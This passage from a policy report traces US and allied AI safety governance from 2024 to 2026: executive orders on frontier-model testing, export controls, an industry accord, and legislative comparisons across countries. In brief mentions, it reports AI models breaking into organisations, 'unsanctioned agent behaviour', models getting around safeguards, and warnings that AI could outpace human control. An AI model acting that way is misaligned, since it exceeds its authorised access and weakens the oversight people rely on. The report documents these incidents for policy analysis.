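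Becerra could revoke such an order in his first week. Newsom wanted the bills to pass in a special session so that they could take effect at once, but the new legislature would not meet until 7 December. Becerra would therefore probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session.

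## April to December 2026: Washington returns to testing frontier models

In 2026 Trump partly changed his position on frontier AI without a change of government, as Newsom had. Trump had taken office promising to remove Biden's restrictions on AI developers. By June 2026 he was asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and his commerce secretary had briefly required one company to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models.

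### Mythos and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of its model Claude Mythos. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws still unknown to the makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An attacker with the same model could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them. OpenAI soon announced its own cyber model, and the two together effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

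The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk" (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it.

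The dispute may have affected the US institute too. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, directed it for only a few days in April before the administration dismissed him. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him.

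On 5 May the institute announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside its renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This is useful because testers learn little from a model's refusal about what it could do for someone who got past that refusal.

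The institute also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. This supports the anonymous claim that testing had continued since Biden left office, but the figure is a running total, not broken down by presidency.

### From a drug-style approval to a voluntary review

The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an order to create a much stricter system, under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, a power that no federal agency had over AI models.

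The final order was much weaker than its drafts. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made government review compulsory. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft in May and, on 2 June, signed a version with a 30-day limit. Mondaq describes the result as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

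David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer". He argued that companies could now complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the 30 days were calendar days.

### What the June order asks of developers

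The review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.

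If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these outside organisations, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may come even later.

No developer has to take part. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer that takes part can still release a model after a bad result, as it could under Biden's order.

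The review covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of human control. The US institute can still study those dangers under its own agreements, but the NSA has no instruction to consider them when it decides which models to review. NIST's director helps design the review through the commerce secretary, but is not one of the officials the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

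The order's instructions to federal agencies are compulsory. The order gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. According to Klare, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously, and it bans using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have repeatedly acted against administration policy. Klare reads that clause as a response to Anthropic's refusal in February. The clause makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on their own safeguards.

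### Eighteen days of compulsory licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing under the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish the letter, and the public learned of it from Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

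Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. He therefore did not need the June order. Its ban on licensing did not restrain him, because it limits only how officials may read that section. The Commerce Department had stopped enforcing Biden's export rule on chips and model weights thirteen months earlier, but the Act's powers were still available.

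Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the requirement on 30 June. In the meantime, the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. The episode probably made the voluntary review look less voluntary to other developers, who now knew that the government could take a model off the market with a letter.

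### A review with unpublished rules

The White House finished the framework for the review by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It then declined to publish the framework. Trump's order had classified the test but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to see the details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

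On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

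The test itself could reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and the test tasks might be useful to attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the best models is commercially valuable, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials who help grant it could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration.

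The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for funding, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing criteria would be easy, but outside assessors would need time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

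Testing went ahead before the framework was in place. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google provided early access to a cyber model later that month.

### The September accord and the word "super"

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House accord. Microsoft, which had agreed to testing in May, did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the signatories promised to have independent auditors check whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to prevent those systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended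 ways. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

The deadlines for hiring auditors and convening independent committees date from 3 December, when officials met the companies again. Each company also agreed to form an internal safety team and announce a process for monitoring its models by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but would only "aim" to have the committees meet by then. The FTC could, however, bring a deception case against a company that falsely told its customers it had been audited.

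On the day of the signing, Trump also issued his order on the term "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that, according to the order, the term better reflects the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He asked officials to develop a possible new federal definition within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, so the change makes official documents harder to read.

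### The institute's third name and the Super Intelligence Force

By 12 October the US institute had its third name, CAISSI, but its tasks had changed less than its management. The news site The Information reported that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to CNA's account of the report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier, around the time Mythos appeared, to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Working in the White House could make it harder for the three officials to deliver a result the president's advisers did not want.

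On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. According to TechRadar, the force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. Its remit is therefore wider than the June order's, though Trump described its purpose as keeping America ahead in AI.

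The Force had published no findings by early December. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end around 1 February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline. The Force's charter allows the administration to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere.

The Justice Department's November task force on AI crime and litigation is the department's main contact with the Force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it also takes over the work of the team that Attorney General Pam Bondi had set up to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore coordinate prosecutions for AI misuse and lawsuits against states that regulate AI.

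### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Export letter, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | Classified threshold for cyber abilities | Officials' decision about two named models | A company's signature |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None, but developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Obtain a licence before giving foreigners access | Promise of internal controls and outside audits |
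| Testing body | The developer, with voluntary tests by the US institute | NSA and other agencies, including the US institute | None announced | Auditors hired by the company |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | President's authority over agencies | Export Control Reform Act | None |
| Penalty | Set by the Defense Production Act | None | Set by export law | None |
| Who can end it | Any president | Any president, or a developer that stops taking part | Commerce secretary | Any signatory |

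Trump's June order is better designed than Biden's in one respect, because it selects models by what they can do rather than by computing power. But the NSA needs a working model to test and keeps its threshold secret, so a developer cannot tell before training whether the review will apply.

In other respects the 2026 order is weaker, because it only invites developers to cooperate, while Biden's required them to answer the government's questions. The government does gain direct access to the models, which Biden's officials could get only through the institute's voluntary agreements. Goldman wrote in May that the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had opposed. That description fits the administration's aims better than it fits the order signed a month later, though the export letter went further than anything Biden's administration had done to a single developer.

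### Why the administration changed course

New capabilities explain the June order best. Mythos appeared in April, and Hassett called it "the first" of the models that the government had to prepare for. The order that followed covers only hacking ability, which had made Mythos famous. Of the possible explanations, this one also gives testing the best chance of lasting, because later models are unlikely to be worse at hacking and a president from either party would have the same reason to test them.

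Officials who had seen the same evidence about Mythos disagreed about whether to make the review compulsory. It is voluntary because those who opposed regulation won most of the argument.

Anthropic's disclosures and the attack on Hugging Face came in July, too late to have caused the June order. Klare also mentions earlier evidence of models getting around their safeguards, but the order does not deal with models that act on their own. The September accord does, and its promise to prevent unintended hacking closely matches what happened over the summer.

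Changes of personnel probably mattered less. Sacks, who Goldman says best embodied the administration's opposition to regulation, had left his post by May. His departure may have made the return to testing easier, but the final order still contained the shorter review he favoured. Trump and Lutnick, who signed the most important measures, had been in office since early 2025.

In a poll cited by Tom's Hardware, 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, and 73 percent said they would resist a data centre in their neighbourhood. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, a good time to respond to such concerns. But Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and an order to rename the technology suggests he saw its unpopularity at least partly as a branding problem.

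Another explanation is that officials wanted power over the companies, particularly Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she worried that evaluations would be "another political tool". The supply chain label and the export letter both targeted Anthropic. But Anthropic also had the model that most worried officials, and Lutnick lifted the licence requirement within three weeks, which would be odd if the aim had been to punish the company.

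### Would the 2026 measures survive a new government?

The June order was still in force in October, and companies were still setting dates under the accord in December. Neither would be harder to end than Biden's order was. In Lowande and Poznansky's terms, the June order is mostly reversible because it assigns duties and sets up procedures. The clearinghouse is one exception, since software flaws that companies have patched stay patched after a revocation.

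Stanford's researchers could check agencies' progress on Biden's 2023 order line by line, but nobody outside the process can do that for the framework, because the White House has not published it. A later government could raise the NSA's threshold until no model qualified for review, while the order remained in force.

Money and staff are the programme's weakest points. Trump made the June order subject to existing appropriations. Congress had approved $55 million for NIST's AI research in January 2026, but that was separate from the institute's own budget, which the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, called inadequate. Fall resigned after three months, and the reported move to the White House would further reduce the institute's leadership. The Force is not a permanent body.

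The review is too new to judge firmly whether it still serves its original purpose. That purpose was narrow from the start, so the review could fulfil it without covering biological risks or loss of control. The institute has moved back towards what its founders intended. Lutnick's 2025 reorientation had given it other tasks alongside model testing, such as resisting foreign regulation, but by the middle of 2026 testing was again what the White House most wanted from it.

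Support from the companies may protect these measures better than their legal form does. Developers have little reason to lobby against a 30-day review that causes no delay, and hospitals and banks that receive early access to defensive tools would have a reason to defend it. In Foster's model, this kind of policy feedback keeps executive action in place. Small developers that the White House left out of the August meeting have the opposite incentive, and the next administration may be sympathetic to them.

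## Britain, Canada, South Korea and the EU compared, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, the effect of a change of government is hard to separate from the effect of legal form, because Trump opposed much of Biden's AI policy and almost all of that policy took legal forms that a president can undo alone. Political change and legal form combined differently elsewhere. Britain changed its prime minister in 2024 and again in 2026, and no statute protected its AI testing institute either time. In Canada, an AI bill failed but a directive stayed in force. South Korea and the European Union each adopted an AI law shortly before an election.

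### Britain's missing AI bill

Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024, when Labour defeated the Conservatives. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Starmer kept the AI safety institute that the Conservatives had founded, but he left office two years later without introducing a bill to create the promised rules. According to Mondaq, his successor had still made no progress on the bill in September 2026.

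Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons throughout, so Starmer had the votes to pass a bill. But ministers would also have had to find parliamentary time and decide what to demand of the companies, while keeping the institute mostly required them to leave it alone.

Ministers usually announce their bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq does not expect another speech before late 2027. The government can introduce a bill mid-session, but it has given no sign of doing so.

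Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI capable of seriously damaging British security. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. Mondaq called the bill arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain so far, but thought it unlikely to pass, because bills from individual members rarely do without government support. The government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency.

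### Burnham abolishes the science department

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a general election. He immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without passing a law.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham divided the department's work on AI. The business department took over AI adoption and emerging technologies, and the culture department took over a government unit that develops AI tools. The institute went to a new central department serving the prime minister and cabinet, which Raconteur calls the Cabinet Office. Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, Starmer's junior minister for AI, and let him attend cabinet meetings.

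The institute was now closer to the prime minister than ever, but people who knew it well were worried. Raconteur reports that Ian Hogarth, its chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Industry estimates put the possible delay at six months. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he no longer expected to get anything done before September or October.

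The institute seems to have lost less time than that, and its central work was continuing six weeks after the reorganisation. In late August it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, the Cabinet Office said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It also published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

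Staff may have left the institute even though it continued testing. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, but Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist of the institute, but gave no date or reason for his departure. Either change could have come before Burnham took office, so they are weak evidence for Hogarth's warning. Staff numbers from before and after July would be better evidence.

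The administrative side of the move was slow. On 30 November, four months after Burnham abolished the science department, the institute's website still described the institute as part of that department.

### Washington interrupts the tests

The most serious interruption to the British institute's work in 2026 came on 1 September, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials saw it as part of a wider protectionist shift among American developers.

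Three weeks later the White House's role in this became public. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said American systems had to be secure before anyone shared them with partners, adding, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

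Some later reports called the request a ban or an order, but Stan describes only a request, which Anthropic appeared to have followed. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic after the June export licence requirement.

The White House dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for this, confirmed the next day that the institute would again see models before release. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute had resumed testing with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access returned about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

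Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that depends on technology from elsewhere has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was nevertheless confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models.

A British statute would probably not have prevented this. A law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would have given companies a reason to resist the White House, but it could not have cancelled an American request. A developer caught between the two governments might keep its model out of Britain, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The institute's access therefore depended on a foreign government as well as its own, and neither a change of government in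 London nor the institute's legal form explains the interruption.

### The institute's letter and the G20

AI was "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The Week also quotes Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who thought it took two events in late November to get the prime minister "truly exercised": a cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and a letter from the institute.

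That account leaves out Burnham's speech to the United Nations in September. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" on standards for frontier AI and said the subject would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The events of November made the policy more urgent and more detailed, but he had already chosen its direction.

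In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought the prospect of systems improving themselves without people had come much closer in recent months. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

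Burnham cited the letter before a committee of MPs on 30 November and asked the institute to publish it. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for international agreement on four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
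- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". The leaders' summit in Manchester is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said the world could not wait until then to act. The institute was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

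The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street gives no breakdown, so the institute's share is unclear. Even so, the institute was in a stronger position in both money and purpose at the end of 2026 than when Burnham took office. Its work still covered loss of human control.

Burnham was asking other governments to agree on the four guardrails for developers, but he had not put any of them into British law. His ministers preferred to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. In October Narayan proposed using it to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater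 safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. 10 Downing Street described only one amendment on 1 December, a commitment to review whether the bill should cover government services.

The letter's publication also shows how much the institute depends on the prime minister. Its former leaders had considered a statutory footing critical to its independence. It had none when it published an alarming assessment at the prime minister's request, and a prime minister who disliked the conclusion could have kept it private.

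### Canada: a lost bill and a surviving directive

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, and it would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the parliamentary session and all government bills that had not passed, including the one containing the AI act.

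Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election in April. He appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. Solomon did not plan to bring the old bill back unchanged.

The change of prime minister therefore ended the bill only procedurally. The new government was led by the same party but chose a different priority. Like Starmer's government, it kept existing institutions and did not deliver a promised law.

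Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making lasted longer. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued it in 2019. It requires federal departments to assess automated systems before using them, tell people about their use and offer a way to challenge decisions. The cabinet can change it without a vote in Parliament, so it ranks low among legal instruments. Yet Canadians still relied on it for protection in 2026, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

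Canada kept the directive, which binds the government's own departments, but never adopted the bill, which would have bound companies. Because the two covered different groups, they do not give a clean comparison of legal forms. The government has also published a register of federal AI systems, which one study cited by Gaikwad and colleagues describes as offering visibility without a way to contest decisions.

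### South Korea: a law with its fines suspended

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, despite a constitutional crisis. It had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president on 27 December. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, who had won the presidential election of June 2025.

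The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain AI systems and places further duties on AI used in sensitive fields such as health care. Developers of the most powerful models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The government sets the computing threshold for these duties by decree at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's order.

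South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on time even though the presidency changed parties between the vote and the start date. This is limited evidence that statutes are durable, because President Lee's Democratic Party had helped to write the act and had voted for it in December 2024, when the party already had a majority in the Assembly.

The new government's science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so the first could not come until 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. A company that ignored the act in 2026 was breaking the law but ran little financial risk. The grace period makes it impossible to judge yet whether the government will enforce the act.

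Important parts of the law also depend on decisions the government can make alone. A later president could raise the computing threshold by decree or extend the grace period without amending the statute. Britain has no AI act to weaken in this way, but neither government had fined a frontier developer under an AI safety law by the end of 2026.

### The European Union: a law in force and a postponed deadline

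The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two months after elections in which right-wing parties gained seats in the European Parliament. The change of government was only partial, because Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had proposed the act in 2021, began a second term as Commission president.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Their providers have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

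In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the National Law Review. The Parliament and the member states took about eight months to agree to postpone part of the act, compared with more than three years to agree on the original.

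The EU delayed the protections people had expected in August 2026, though it did not repeal its AI act. Colorado's legislature postponed its AI law and then repealed it. The European delay need not lead to repeal, but once legislators have moved a deadline, companies have reason to ask them to move it again.

Reopening a statute exposes all of it to negotiation. In this case, the amending law delayed some protections but also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier safety, had applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

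The election only partly explains the delay. The new Parliament was probably more willing to loosen rules on business, but the proposal came from a Commission president who had been in office since 2019. The old Parliament would also have faced pressure from industry and concern about European competitiveness.

### Does legal form decide how long a protection lasts?

In a brief discussion of American, European and Canadian examples, Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They argue that governments can create and revoke administrative protections quickly, while statutory ones take longer to create but endure. Their research was not designed to measure how long policies last. Most of it concerns North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read its policies alongside reports from other states.

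| Measure | Legal form | Change of leader | Position in late 2026 | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | No statute | Sunak to Starmer, Starmer to Burnham | Kept, moved and given a larger role | No |
| Canadian AI bill | Never enacted | Trudeau to Carney | Lapsed | Not a test, since it had no legal force |
| Canadian directive | Cabinet directive | Trudeau to Carney | In force | No |
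| South Korean AI act | Statute | Yoon to Lee | In force, with fines suspended | Partly |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | New Parliament, same Commission president | Postponed before they applied | Partly |

South Korea best fits the claim that statutes protect AI safety policy, since its act survived a change of party in the presidency. The European act also remained law, but its high-risk duties had not begun. Gaikwad and colleagues mention this delay but still count statutory protection as durable.

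The British institute is the clearest exception, because it survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the abolition of its department without a statute. The Canadian directive is a weaker exception, because it faced only one change of prime minister, within the same party.

The American example in the paper is also evidence against the claim. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that public inventories of government AI persisted from one administration to the next, while the duty to notify people affected by AI disappeared in 2025. They classify the inventories as executive measures, but the notice duty was an executive measure too, so on their own account only one of two protections with the same form survived. The inventories were also backed by a statute, which partly supports the argument about form. The burden on government may matter as well, because notice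 gives members of the public a reason to complain, while an inventory mostly gives officials a list.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that legal form determines who has to agree before a protection ends and roughly how long that takes, but not whether they want to agree. Burnham could move the institute in a day, whereas the European Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree to postpone a deadline, which they were willing to do.

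These four cases are weak evidence about what makes AI safety policy last. As in Foster's model, a law may survive because of its supporters rather than its form. The cases were also not independent, since all four governments worried about losing AI investment and faced an American administration that opposed foreign regulation of its companies. Most of the measures were less than three years old.

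No new leader in these four cases had campaigned against the measure in question, as Trump had against Biden's order. Starmer wanted to strengthen the institute, Burnham and Carney belonged to their predecessors' parties, Lee's party had voted for the Korean act, and von der Leyen stayed in office. The cases therefore show only how measures fare under leaders who broadly accept them. Even a measure with a weak legal form may survive in those conditions. Britain's next general election, due by August 2029, could provide a harder test if the winner opposes the institute, because the new government could close it without Parliament's approval.

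## After the November 2026 elections: ways to make safety policy last, and the case against them

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. A new majority counts as a change of government, but this one changes control only of the legislature. By 3 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Run-offs in Louisiana on 12 December will decide the last two seats (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). In the Senate, CBS News (2026) counts 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans.

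Jones Walker points out that Trump's June order on model testing, his order against state AI laws and the budget office's memorandum on buying AI all stay in force after the election, because none of them needed a vote in Congress. Democrats cannot repeal them without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member votes, a two-thirds vote is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so at the current count Democrats would need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

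### What Congress can do without the president

Each house can hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate. None of this needs 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Companies can legally ignore that request, but Democrats will control the House's subpoena power from January.

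WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that legislators will ask how the US institute's mission has changed since its two renamings, which models it now evaluates, and how the loss of senior staff has affected its independence. The answers could show whether the institute still has enough staff and still does its original job, which outsiders have found hard to judge. Committees could also demand the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models.

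Oversight stops when the majority changes, but documents that a committee has already published stay public. Publication is therefore a hard-to-reverse outcome in Lowande and Poznansky's sense.

The new Senate majority can also reject nominees. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, with only two members, announced that it would no longer pursue companies for practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another. Senators cannot reverse that statement, but they can influence who joins the commission and votes on the next one. Trump can dismiss commissioners, but he needs the Senate's approval to fill their seats permanently.

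Spending bills are the majority's main source of leverage, although it cannot pass one alone. A spending bill needs the president's signature and usually 60 Senate votes, including four from Republicans. But the government cannot run without one, and the funding in place at the election was due to expire on 11 December. Jones Walker notes that Congress could use spending bills to pay for technical staff at NIST or to forbid lawsuits against state AI laws. Trump would have to accept the condition or reject the money that came with it.

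He expects to have the advantage in such negotiations. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) quotes him as claiming "total veto power", though he also said he was open to good ideas.

### The proposals before the new Congress

The main proposals on frontier models come from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of them, and MeriTalk reports on the plans of newly elected members. Bills that the old Congress does not pass expire in January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

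| Proposal | Sponsor | Main duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Developers report incidents, undergo outside audits and keep assessing safety | Introduced in June |
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner, Democrat | NIST leads a process to test and verify models | Part of a framework released in July |
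| Cantwell framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Developers meet NIST standards, pass independent audits before release and report incidents | Six principles |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat | Companies keep the ability to shut their systems down | Planned for the new Congress |
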